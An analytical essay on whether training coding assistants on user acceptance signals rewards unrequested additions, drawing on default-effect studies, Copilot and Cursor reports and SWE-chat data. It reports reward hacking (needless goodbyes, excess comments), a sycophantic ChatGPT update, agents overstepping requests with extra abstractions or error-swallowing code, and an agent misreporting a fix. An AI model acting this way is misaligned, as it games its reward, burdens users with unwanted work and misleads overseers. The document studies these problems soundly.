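# User acceptance as a training signal, and whether it teaches AI models to do more than they were asked

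## How a user's acceptance becomes a reward, and what it can miss

Companies that sell AI assistants record how people respond to the output. For example, they record when a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggested line of code, leaves an AI agent's changes in a file, or clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. An acceptance signal is any such record that a company treats as approval, and several companies train their models on these signals. Since April 2026, GitHub, whose Copilot assistant writes code inside programmers' editors, has trained models on data from people on its individual plans unless they opt out. The data it may use include the outputs users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

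Acceptance is an appealing training signal because the person judging the work is the person who wanted it done. But people also keep things they did not ask for and would not have asked for. If a company rewards a model for whatever users keep, the model may learn to add more than they requested. This hypothesis could fail at several points.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent corrects the faulty line, but it also moves some of the code into a new helper function and writes comments above three functions unrelated to the bug. The programmer runs the tests, sees them pass and keeps all the changes. The product logs them together as one accepted edit.

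The helper and the comments are unrequested initiative, meaning content or actions that go beyond both what the user asked for and what the request needs. If the fix would not work without the helper, the helper would be part of the fix. Real agents also behave this way. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, warns that two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility nobody requested. The guide includes an instruction to counter this, which contains the line "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." It does not attribute the tendency to acceptance data or any other cause.

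The programmer may have kept the helper because it was welcome, because they never read that far down the file, or because they read it, found it pointless and didn't bother to remove it. The last two cases are passive keeping, and the log entry is the same in all three.

### Rewards, reward models and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries, and each score is a number called a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a language model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

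*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code editor Cursor trains the model that makes its suggestions. The model, called the policy, chooses actions with some randomness, and training adjusts the probabilities of those actions according to the reward each one earned. The update follows the average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s), where s is the situation (the state of the user's code), a is the action (the suggestion), π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action, and R is the reward. The user's decision affects the update only through R, which doesn't include the reason for the decision. R also scales the update for the whole suggestion, including any parts that weren't useful.

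People cannot score every response that a training run produces, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts a human verdict, and use its score as the reward. Both human verdicts and predicted ones can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward in ways the designers did not intend. In one simple case, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can put on messages. Users often give hearts to friendly closing messages, and the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye to users who were not ending the conversation.

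In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, points out that every check a developer can build is a proxy for what the user intended, and that optimising against the proxy widens the gap between the two. The paper also notes that users often cannot say everything they expect until they see that something is missing. This complicates the hypothesis, because a request is an incomplete record of what someone wants. Some unrequested additions are therefore wanted, and a training signal that punished all of them would make the assistant worse.

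### Three routes from acceptance to behaviour

The simplest method uses the user's decision directly as the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from a reinforcement-learning software project, describes how the project modified Continue, a coding assistant that offers completions. The modified plugin reports a success when the user presses Tab, and a failure when the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. These reports are the reward, with no separate reward model. Cursor's Tab model also learns from users' decisions, with a positive reward for an accepted suggestion, a negative one for a rejected suggestion and zero when the model shows nothing. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor uses a broader mix of signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes serving a version of the model to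 users, observing their responses and aggregating these into reward signals.

A reward model adds a step between the user's reaction and the reward. At Meta, only about 0.1% of chatbot messages receive a heart, far too few to score responses one at a time during training. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples labelled by whether a heart had followed, trained a model to predict the label, and used its predictions to reward another model, the policy. The reward model can score any response the policy might write, including responses no user ever saw. But the policy then learns what tends to accompany approval. If accepted code happened to contain more comments than rejected code, a reward model could learn to favour comments even where no user cared about them.

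Companies can also use acceptance to choose between finished models. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions at random and compares the results. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company ships a new Copilot completion model only when statistically significant improvements hold up among working developers. Its measures include acceptance rate (the share of shown suggestions that users accept) and accepted-and-retained characters. Suppose one of two candidate models writes more helper functions and comments, and its users end up keeping more text. If that measure decides the launch, every user gets the model that writes more of them, even if neither candidate was trained on acceptance data.

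A single release can combine the routes. For an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. It then decided to launch partly because the users in its A/B test seemed to like the result, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and went along with them too readily. When the same kind of approval is used both to train a model and to evaluate it, the evaluation is unlikely to catch what the training got wrong.

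### What happens when the user does nothing

Products present AI output to users in two different ways. A code completion usually appears as grey text ahead of the cursor and vanishes if the user keeps typing. The user doesn't have to do anything extra to reject it, so pressing Tab records at least a small deliberate act.

*Review and revert agent changes*, part of the manual for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, explains that the editor saves a Copilot agent's pending edits to disk before the user reviews them, so running the program runs the changed code. The user can then press Keep, which clears the pending mark, or Undo, which reverses the edit. GitHub (2025) chose these names because Copilot applies and saves the changes anyway. If the user does nothing, the edit stays. Such arrangements influence people through what economists call the default effect, the tendency to stay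 with whatever option applies if they do nothing. Economists have measured this effect in choices as important as pension saving.

Users can keep edits without looking at them. According to Visual Studio Code, staging a change (marking it for inclusion in the next saved version of a project) automatically keeps the corresponding pending edits. In an older type of session, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, a user can have the editor keep all edits after a set delay. The list of pending edits also omits changes that an agent made through terminal commands or scripts, so the user has to find those separately. A company that counted every change left in place as approved would include all of these changes.

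The two displays differ less once a user has pressed Tab, because the completion is then in the file too and stays there unless the user changes it. Acceptance rate therefore measures a choice the user had to make, while retention, meaning how much of the accepted text is still there some time later, partly measures a choice the user could avoid. Hearts and thumbs are like the Tab key in that inaction counts against the model. Han and colleagues, for example, labelled every message without a heart as a zero.

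When a user says nothing about a result in a conversation, the developer has to decide how to count that silence. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had a language model read 535,737 exchanges between a company's software engineers and a coding assistant, and classify each reply by the verdict it implied. The team instructed the model to count accepting a result and moving straight on to a new requirement as implicit approval, but to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A developer who counted every reply without a complaint as a success would get a success rate of about 80%, even though few replies showed clear approval.

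### When a user keeps something harmful

A sensible user may keep an addition that makes things worse. Suppose the user has already noticed the addition. Let v be its value to the user, negative if it does harm, and let c be the effort still needed to judge and delete it. Keeping the addition yields v. Deleting it yields −c, because the addition is gone and the effort is spent. The user therefore keeps it whenever v is greater than −c.

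If deleting an addition took no effort, c would be zero and users would keep only what helped them. When c is positive, an addition whose value is between −c and zero is harmful, but the user is still better off leaving it than deleting it. The log records these additions as successes, just like the ones that delighted the user. Additions the user never notices also stay, even if their value is far below −c.

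Suppose the bug fix saves the programmer 10 minutes, someone later spends 2 minutes reading around the helper function, and removing the function now would take 3 minutes.

| What happens (invented numbers) | Programmer's net gain | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers the fix alone and the programmer keeps it | 10 minutes | A kept edit |
| The agent delivers fix and helper and the programmer keeps both | 10 − 2 = 8 minutes | A kept edit |
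| The agent delivers fix and helper and the programmer deletes the helper | 10 − 3 = 7 minutes | A partly removed edit |
| The agent delivers fix and helper and the programmer undoes everything | 0 minutes | An undone edit |

Given the fix and the helper together, the programmer keeps both and gains 8 minutes, the best result available. The fix alone would have gained 10, but it wasn't offered. The acceptance correctly shows that keeping both is better than deleting something. But training requires knowing whether the output is better than one without the helper, which the programmer never saw.

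The 2 minutes are the weakest part of the calculation for a real user, because that time is spent later and often by somebody else. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of coding agents that go on refactoring for as long as a user prompts them to, notes that someone must review an unnecessary edit and, once it is merged, maintain it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) cites earlier research that found larger changes take longer to review. A programmer who doesn't count this time will keep more edits than the model predicts. The training signal will also miss this time if feedback is collected too early. At Cursor, according to Jackson and colleagues, Composer generally receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

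Bundling, which means presenting requested and unrequested parts together so that one verdict covers both, can considerably widen the band of harm that users accept. In Visual Studio, Copilot users can keep or undo each chunk of an edit separately, or keep or undo all edits since their last such decision at once. Suppose a programmer had only the second option, and the edits combined a requested fix worth 10 minutes with an unrequested helper. The programmer would keep both as long as the helper wasted less than 10 minutes. If they could delete the helper separately in 3 minutes, they would keep it only if it wasted less than 3. In general, users put up with harm up to the value of the part they asked for or the time it takes to remove the addition, whichever is smaller.

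### Tolerating an addition and rewarding it

A reward based on what users keep can fail to penalize unrequested additions without encouraging them, so training on it won't necessarily lead a model to add more.

Suppose a model includes a helper function in a share q of its answers. Answers with the helper earn an average reward R₁, and answers without it earn R₀. The overall average is qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀, so raising q increases it only if R₁ is larger than R₀. With a yes-or-no reward, R₁ and R₀ are the two acceptance rates. If users keep 90% of fixes both with and without the helper, reinforcement learning on average does not push q in either direction, even though every helper takes up 2 minutes of somebody's time.

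Training a model to copy accepted outputs, instead of reinforcing them, gives the same result. Imagine 100 answers, 30 of them with a helper, and a 90% acceptance rate for both sorts. The accepted set contains 27 answers with a helper and 63 without, so the share with a helper is still 30%, and a model that imitates this set will keep adding helpers at the same rate. All these numbers are invented, but in general, if users passively keep a model's additions, a yes-or-no signal preserves the rate at which the model makes them. Training increases that rate only if the additions raise the chance of acceptance. This could happen if users take comments as a sign of care, or if some of the extras are useful. Additions could just as easily lower the chance of acceptance, since every added line gives the user one more thing to dislike.

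A reward that grows with the amount of accepted text can favor longer suggestions even when users reject them more often. In an invented example, one style of code completion suggests 40 characters and users accept it 40% of the time, while another suggests 70 characters and users accept it 36% of the time. A reward based only on acceptance rate favors the short style. A reward based on accepted characters favors the long style, which averages 25.2 accepted characters per suggestion (0.36 × 70), compared with 16 for the short style (0.40 × 40). The long style would keep this advantage until its acceptance rate fell below about 23%, even though the additional rejected suggestions can annoy users.

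Companies use measures like this, at least to judge their products. *The Golden Metrics*, a post from the company behind the coding agent Devin, explains a measure called characters per opportunity. It includes the acceptance rate and the average length of an accepted suggestion, on the reasoning that a long suggestion and a short snippet differ in value, all else equal. That reasoning is sound up to a point. A suggestion with 30 extra characters deserves its higher score if they are the line the programmer was about to type, but it gets the same score if they are a comment the programmer leaves in because deleting it is a nuisance.

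Averaging over many edits can have a similar effect, even when the reward doesn't measure length. In another invented example, a company rewards an agent for the share of its edits that are still in place a day later. An agent that makes one difficult change, which survives 80% of the time, scores 80% on average. If it also adds a comment that survives 96% of the time, the average rises to 88%, even though the difficult change is no better. The average rises because harmless filler is more likely to survive than real work.

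### What the hypothesis needs

Acceptance can teach models to do more than users ask only if users often passively keep additions they don't want. If users mostly read an agent's changes and remove what they don't want, or if most of what they leave in place is welcome, kept edits are a fair guide to what users want. A high acceptance rate can't settle the question, because the rate would be high whether users wanted the additions or kept them passively. Settling it requires evidence about what users notice and what they would have chosen if the addition had not already been there.

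The reward must also be higher for an output with an unrequested addition than for the same output without it. Whether it is depends on the reward formula and any penalties applied with it. A product that rewards accepted characters and one that penalizes each rejected suggestion may collect the same keystrokes but push a model in opposite directions, the first towards longer output and the second towards suggesting nothing.

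Finally, companies have to train or select models on the signal strongly enough to change their behavior. GitHub's privacy policy permits training on accepted outputs, but this doesn't establish that acceptance is ever used as a reward, because a company can also use those outputs as examples of good code. When acceptance is a reward, it is usually weighed against other rewards. Han and colleagues held the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. At 0.1, the model received more hearts and they saw no obvious reward hacking, but at 0.3 the needless goodbyes appeared.

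## Whether people keep what they did not ask for

The hypothesis depends on users leaving unwanted additions in place. The oldest evidence that people do this comes from research in economics and psychology on how people respond to an option someone else has already selected for them. Data on AI output is newer and far more plentiful, but harder to interpret.

### What the classic default studies measured

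Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied automatic enrolment in a large American company's 401(k) plan, a workplace pension. Before the change, employees joined only if they signed up. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees who did nothing, at a contribution rate and in an investment fund it had picked. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives participation rates of 86% with automatic enrolment and 50% without. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report a larger increase among new employees, 48 percentage points, presumably because they use a different comparison group. Across the whole workforce, which included people hired under the old rule, they put the increase at 11 points after fifteen months.

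Higher membership alone is weak evidence that people passively keep what they are given, because many who had never signed up may have wanted a pension and not got round to the form. The contribution rate and the fund are stronger evidence. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled kept both by doing nothing, although few employees hired earlier had picked that combination. The earlier employees' choices show what people ask for, but an acceptance log offers no such comparison because it contains only what people keep.

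In the best-known study of defaults, an online experiment from 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein told some participants that they were organ donors unless they said otherwise, told others that they were not donors unless they said so, and asked a third group to choose with no default. Anyone could switch with a mouse click. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default.

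For unrequested additions, the 3-point gap between 82% and 79% matters more than the 40-point gap between the two defaults, which people usually cite. About as many people stayed donors by default as chose to donate when asked outright, so few of them seem to have kept something they would have refused. The default mattered mainly when people had to opt in, because it left willing donors off the register. Similarly, a programmer who keeps an unrequested test may have been willing to accept one if offered, even though they would never have thought to ask.

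The gap in consent rates is wider in national organ donation registers than in the experiment. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, cite consent rates in the high nineties in countries that presume consent, and far lower ones in countries where donors must sign up. Those rates overstate the effect on actual donations. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the field evidence, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate.

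### How large the effect is, and how far to trust it

Jachimowicz and colleagues, including Johnson from the organ-donation experiment, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no clear effect and two showing a clear effect in the opposite direction. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any new setting. The search for studies ended in May 2017, years before coding agents existed.

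The researchers compared people who had to opt out with people who had to opt in, and excluded studies that compared either group only with people who had to make a choice. The 27-point difference therefore includes both people who kept something they would have declined if they had to choose and people who wanted something but would not have got round to requesting it. Only the first group is evidence for the hypothesis about AI additions, and the pooled studies don't separate the two.

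Published effects may also be too large, because journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this with trim-and-fill, which uses lopsidedness in the spread of results to estimate which studies are missing. They estimated that eight studies with *larger* effects were missing, and adding these raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution, because a companion test can mislead when results vary this much.

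Others have been more sceptical. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a broad collection of experiments on nudges, of which defaults are one kind, and concluded that publication bias could account for the average effect. This result concerns nudges in general and doesn't show that defaults have no effect. In 2024 James Choi and several co-authors found that automatic enrolment in pensions adds less to long-run saving than the early studies suggested, partly because people leave their jobs and withdraw the money. The effect of a default may therefore fade over the years, and a user who commits an unwanted helper function now may still remove it in a later rewrite.

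The most useful qualification for AI products is that the effect of a default can depend on how much time people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one of them preregistered and with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments. Defaults that favoured the desired action had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial or absent advantage when they had longer. If the same holds for code, how much users passively keep depends on how fast they are working, and they might keep an addition in a hurried review that they would reject in a careful one.

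### Effort, advice and loss

Psychologists have proposed three reasons why people stay with a default, and each makes a different prediction about AI additions.

The first is that deleting an addition may take more effort than it is worth. If effort is the reason, users should keep fewer extras when a product lets them remove each part with one click, and more when the extras are mixed into the code they asked for.

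People may also take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea thought that some employees had read the company's chosen fund as an investment recommendation. A programmer could similarly take an unrequested check for missing values as a sign that values do sometimes go missing. If so, users should keep more from a model they trust, and more in code they know less well. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Making deletion easier would make little difference, because the user has noticed the addition and wants to keep it. Strictly, then, this isn't passive keeping. But if the values never go missing, the model still gets approval for useless code.

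The last explanation is loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up counts as a loss. If this explanation is right, users should keep more code when it is already in the file than when the same code is shown as a proposal, even if accepting and refusing took one click each. Visual Studio Code saves an agent's edits before the user reviews them, which would then lead users to keep more of the edits even if rejecting them took no extra effort.

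To compare the explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each one applied to each study's design. Defaults worked better in studies where they looked like a recommendation, and better where they looked like the status quo, though the evidence for the status quo effect weakened under an alternative calculation. Effort made no detectable difference, but the studies hardly varied it, so this result doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Most opt-outs in a psychology experiment take a single click or tick of a box, whereas finding and removing an abstraction that runs through six files takes longer.

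### What survives in real coding sessions

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents on public projects. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that records each session and links it to the resulting commit, the version of the code the developer saves to the project's history. The researchers replayed the agent's file edits in order, tagged every line it added and checked which of them reached the commit.

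In the September 2026 version of the dataset, 59.4% did, up from 44.3% in the April release. Between the two releases, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The rise may therefore be due as much to who joined the dataset as to better agents or more lenient users.

*SWE-chat* doesn't label lines as requested or unrequested, so a figure near 60% is little evidence against passive keeping, even though much of the code disappears. Suppose agents write 1,000 lines, of which users requested 800, and 594 lines reach the commit. The users may have thrown out all 200 extra lines and kept 74% of what they asked for, or they may have kept all 200 and only 49% of what they asked for. Even a count of surviving extra lines would not show why the users kept them.

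The missing lines are ambiguous too, because users didn't delete all of them. When Baumann and colleagues exclude the lines that agents themselves overwrote, survival rises to 65.4%. The increase implies that agents replaced a little under a tenth of their own output before the commit. The researchers say this typically happens after a user objects and tells the agent to redo something, so many of these rewrites are the user's rejections. But an agent can also rewrite a line because its own test failed, which isn't evidence of what the user thought.

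A further 29.8% of agent-written lines fall under "human deletion", meaning the user chose not to commit them. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so users had not just moved it. Some deletions may still not reflect disapproval. Agents often write throwaway scripts to test ideas, and if an agent deletes one with a terminal command, a method that replays file edits could count it as code the user rejected.

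The clearest sign that survival can rise for the wrong reason comes from vibe coding, the researchers' term for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Users kept 65.0% of agent-written lines in these sessions, against 55.9% when they and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say that the agents may have better matched what users wanted, or the users may have checked the code less closely. Their security figures suggest the second explanation. Using Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, they found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in collaborative ones.

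This evidence is limited because a third of all the warnings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, and because people who vibe-code may build different kinds of software. A security hole can be in code the user asked for just as easily as in an extra. The comparison shows that a higher survival rate can go with worse code, but it doesn't show that users were keeping work they hadn't requested.

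The sample also over-represents successful sessions, because a session never enters the dataset if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. The real survival rate is therefore probably lower. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The survival figures are based on the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to a commit.

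### How often users object

Users in *SWE-chat* often pushed back on the agent. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken in 45.7% of turns in Claude Code sessions, the only sessions the researchers used for this count. Including interruptions, the share was 50.2%. The rate was about the same in vibe coding as elsewhere, so even people who let the agent write all the code told it when something went wrong.

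A language model labelled these replies, and on 100 test examples it agreed with human judges 79% of the time about whether a reply was pushback. It was instructed to include replies from users who had changed their own minds, and to lean towards pushback if a reply contained words such as "undo", "wrong" or "broken". The Qwen Team's more cautious classifier marked only a fifth of company engineers' replies as negative. The two groups of users differ, but some of the gap must come from the labelling rules.

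Frequent objections are good evidence that users don't accept everything, but weaker evidence about whether they accept small extras. The examples Baumann and colleagues give include an animation that still looks wrong, a feature that still fails after the agent reported fixing it, and an agent that ran installation commands when the user wanted an edit to a text file. These faults get in the user's way, while a redundant helper function that works gives users no reason to write back.

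Users were also rarely asked an open question like the one the third group got in the organ-donation experiment. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. When an agent adds something without asking, the user can decline it only after it is in the file.

### Accepting first and checking later

A user at least has to press Tab to accept a code completion, but people often press it before deciding whether to keep the code. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers short tasks to complete with GitHub Copilot. Straight afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They used the label "deferring thought" 61 times, for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. Some wanted to read the code in colour instead of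 Copilot's grey preview, and others wanted to see where a series of one-line suggestions was heading.

Programmers accepted 98% of the suggestions they saw in this state, compared with 34% overall. Because accepting is part of the label's definition, this contrast is less informative than what programmers did next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, but only 18% of those they had checked first. The two groups of suggestions were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

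This result is mixed evidence for the hypothesis. It shows that programmers can press Tab out of curiosity rather than approval, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates. But programmers also came back to clean up, which people passively keeping suggestions would not do, though after deferring they went straight on to check the suggestion only 53% of the time. The conditions also favoured checking, since the average task took 12 minutes and a researcher ran each session over a video call. Someone reviewing forty agent edits before a meeting has more to check and less reason to return to any one of them.

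The researchers recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in place after some period, such as ten minutes. Tracking whether edits persist, as Cursor does for its agent Composer, would filter out code that users accepted only so they could look at it, but would still count code that a user meant to check and then forgot.

### What predicts acceptance

If users accepted suggestions mainly for their quality, the suggestion itself should be the best predictor of acceptance. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from the code, the suggestion and the user's recent actions, using 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. The model was right 81.1% of the time. Always guessing "reject" would have been right about 78% of the time, because users turned down that share of suggestions in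 the test data, but the model was considerably better than chance at ranking accepted suggestions above rejected ones.

The researchers then looked at the 21 programmers who had labelled their own sessions with what they were doing at the time. Their model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. Some of that gain must come from the "deferring thought" label, which almost guarantees acceptance. But programmers who were thinking about what to write next accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw. This suggests that they often reject good suggestions just because they come at a bad moment.

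Habit also affects acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,329 interactions from a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more in the past, if the project had a history of higher acceptance, or if suggestions came less often. A model that used features of this kind predicted decisions with 92.2% accuracy on a dataset balanced between acceptances and rejections, and the developer's past acceptance ratio was one of its two most important features.

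The other was the version of the programming environment. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions, even though the company confirmed that newer versions generally went with newer AI models. Perhaps the older models were better suited to the work, or perhaps people who put off updates also accept more suggestions. The data are observational, so they don't show which explanation is right. A company that used acceptance to score its models could have concluded that its newer ones were worse.

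These findings make acceptance a less reliable measure of quality, but they don't by themselves suggest that it teaches models to do more than they were asked. Acceptance would teach this only if habitual accepters received more extras than other people, or if extras made a given person more likely to accept. Jiang and colleagues did not set out to test either possibility.

For completions, some evidence suggests that acceptance can favor shorter suggestions instead. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point and ranked the fragments by predicted acceptance. When the prompt held only the problem description, the ranking did not favor any length. When the prompt also included a line or more of the solution, the top-ranked fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining solution for more than 60 problems. For at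 least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. A user is more likely to accept one word than seven lines. The researchers warn that their acceptance predictor learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short. Even so, a training signal that counts against every doubtful line could teach a model to offer less than the user needs.

### When passive keeping is likely

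None of these studies of AI output gave users the same draft with and without an unrequested addition, so none of them measures whether users keep an addition just because it is already there. A test could copy the organ-donation experiment. Some users would receive a draft with the addition, others would receive the draft without it and could ask for it, and the rest would have to say whether they wanted it. As an invented example, suppose 85% keep the addition when it is there, 5% ask for it when it is missing, and 30% say yes when asked. Then roughly 25% of users want the addition but would not have requested it, and 55% keep it but would have declined it, while existing logs would record only that 85% kept it.

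Until someone has numbers like these, the argument has to combine the default studies with what programmers have been observed to do. Together they make it implausible that users passively keep everything. Users object in a large share of turns, discard a good deal of code and often edit what they accepted in haste. They will probably notice an addition that breaks a test, changes what appears on the screen or fills the review with unfamiliar files, and they can then tell the agent in one sentence to remove it.

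Users are much more likely to passively keep an addition when it is small, plausible and part of a change they wanted. For example, an agent might fix a failing import and also wrap the call in code that catches every error and continues. The program now runs, so nothing prompts the user to look. If they do look, the error handling resembles good practice, and they may assume the agent had a reason for it. To remove it, they would have to work out whether the fix depends on it, which could take more time than they expect to lose by leaving it. Months later, the wrapper may hide a real failure from someone who never saw the original request.

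The same user might catch an unrequested wrapper on a quiet morning and miss it late on a Friday. Passive keeping is therefore likely to be most common among users who delegate most and review fastest, and these users also generate many accepted edits. In *SWE-chat*, vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over half in recent months. A company that trains on kept edits without accounting for how closely users reviewed them will increasingly train its models on edits that got the least review.

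## GitHub Copilot: from acceptance rate to retained characters

GitHub has published a good deal about how it measures Copilot's suggestions and trains the models that write them. Its first main measure, acceptance rate, risked favouring suggestions that did too little. Later, during reinforcement learning, one of its models began writing too many comments.

### Why acceptance rate came first

GitHub couldn't directly measure whether Copilot made programmers more productive, so its researchers surveyed them. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 replies from users of the free preview to four weeks of usage records. Of all the measures they tried, acceptance rate correlated best with the answers. Its correlation with an average of twelve survey items was 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

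Measures of what happened after users accepted a suggestion correlated less with how productive they felt. The share of a user's accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation, and the average length of those suggestions had almost none (0.03). This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, but in hindsight they thought it made sense, because a programmer can use a suggestion as a template and then rework it.

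A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. It also compares different users, and people who like Copilot may both press Tab more and report feeling productive, so the result doesn't show that a model with a higher acceptance rate would help anyone more. The researchers warned against optimising acceptance rate blindly. They reasoned that if Copilot cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, many single acceptances would become two, with few extra rejections and no benefit to the user.

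In October 2025 GitHub described a similar problem. It had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which is the opposite of adding too much.

"Optimised" need not mean that GitHub trained a model on users' decisions. In interviews GitHub published in May 2023, its engineers said they had improved the results from OpenAI's models largely by changing the models' input. The researcher John Berryman said that adding similar text from the user's other open files brought "a huge lift in our acceptance rate and characters retained". GitHub was therefore already tracking retention in 2023, and later gave it more weight.

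### What retained characters count

Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, define accepted and retained characters as the characters a user accepts and has not reverted 30 seconds or five minutes later, averaged across users. Roughly, the count for one user is

suggestions shown × acceptance rate × average length of an accepted suggestion × share of its characters still in place.

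Splitting a suggestion in two no longer raises the count, because the two halves contain as many characters as the whole. But only the last factor depends on what the user does after pressing Tab, and the Microsoft teams caution that longer suggestions alone can raise the count.

GitHub reported that its October 2025 completion model produced 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. GitHub interprets the first figure to mean that more of each suggestion stays in the final code. That may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it. If users saw as many suggestions as before, the higher acceptance rate accounts for most of the gain, leaving about 7% more retained characters per accepted suggestion (1.20 ÷ 1.12). That 7% could come from users deleting less or from longer suggestions. The new model also responded with 35% less delay, so users may have seen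 more suggestions.

The measure accounts for suggestions that people accept and then delete, including those that the programmers studied by Mozannar and colleagues accepted before checking them properly. Five minutes is long enough to catch most of these deletions. In the data from Ziegler and colleagues, 86% of accepted suggestions were still mostly unchanged (edits amounted to less than a third of the text) after 30 seconds, 77% after five minutes and 76% after ten.

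A comment that nobody bothers to delete still counts as much toward retained characters as working code. GitHub lets users accept only part of a suggestion, so they can leave out a comment at the end, but this helps less when the comment comes before the code they want. If a colleague removes the comment in a review the following week, it is too late to affect the count.

Retained characters also don't always reflect annoyances that users notice immediately. In one experiment, the Microsoft teams stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions, but their retained characters hardly changed. In an earlier round, two candidate models met all the quantitative criteria, but further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines.

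### The model that wrote too many comments

GitHub trained its October 2025 model with reinforcement learning on three axes:

- **Quality** meant valid code that compiles and follows the project's style.
- **Relevance** meant staying on task and respecting the surrounding code.
- **Helpfulness** meant saving the programmer manual effort and preferring modern programming interfaces.

An early version over-optimised for longer completions and added too many comments, which GitHub describes as reward hacking. In response, GitHub added "comment guardrails" and penalised unnecessary commentary.

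The excess comments are what the hypothesis predicts, but GitHub does not say that rewarding user acceptance produced them. Its account describes acceptance rate and retained characters as measures for comparing models in A/B tests. A connection is possible, because GitHub was by then judging models partly by retained characters, which increase with length. The three axes could also explain the comments. A scorer looking for helpful code might prefer code with explanations, and a check that the code compiles would not penalize them, since comments don't prevent compilation. GitHub gives no figures for the excess comments and doesn't say whether any users saw that version.

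Several layers of evaluation could have caught the problem before release. GitHub first runs candidate models on code repositories with good tests and checks whether the completed programs build and pass. Comments would easily get through this stage. A separate language model then scores completions on the same three axes, and "overreach" lowers the relevance score. Next, developers at GitHub and its partners compare models in their own work, and specialists in particular programming languages review the output. A/B tests come last. Of these checks, evaluation by programmers who have to read the comments is probably the most likely to catch the problem, and an A/B test that rewards retained characters is perhaps the least likely.

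The penalty covers only one kind of padding. If the underlying reward still favoured length, a model could learn to add redundant checks or optional parameters, which are harder to identify automatically as unnecessary.

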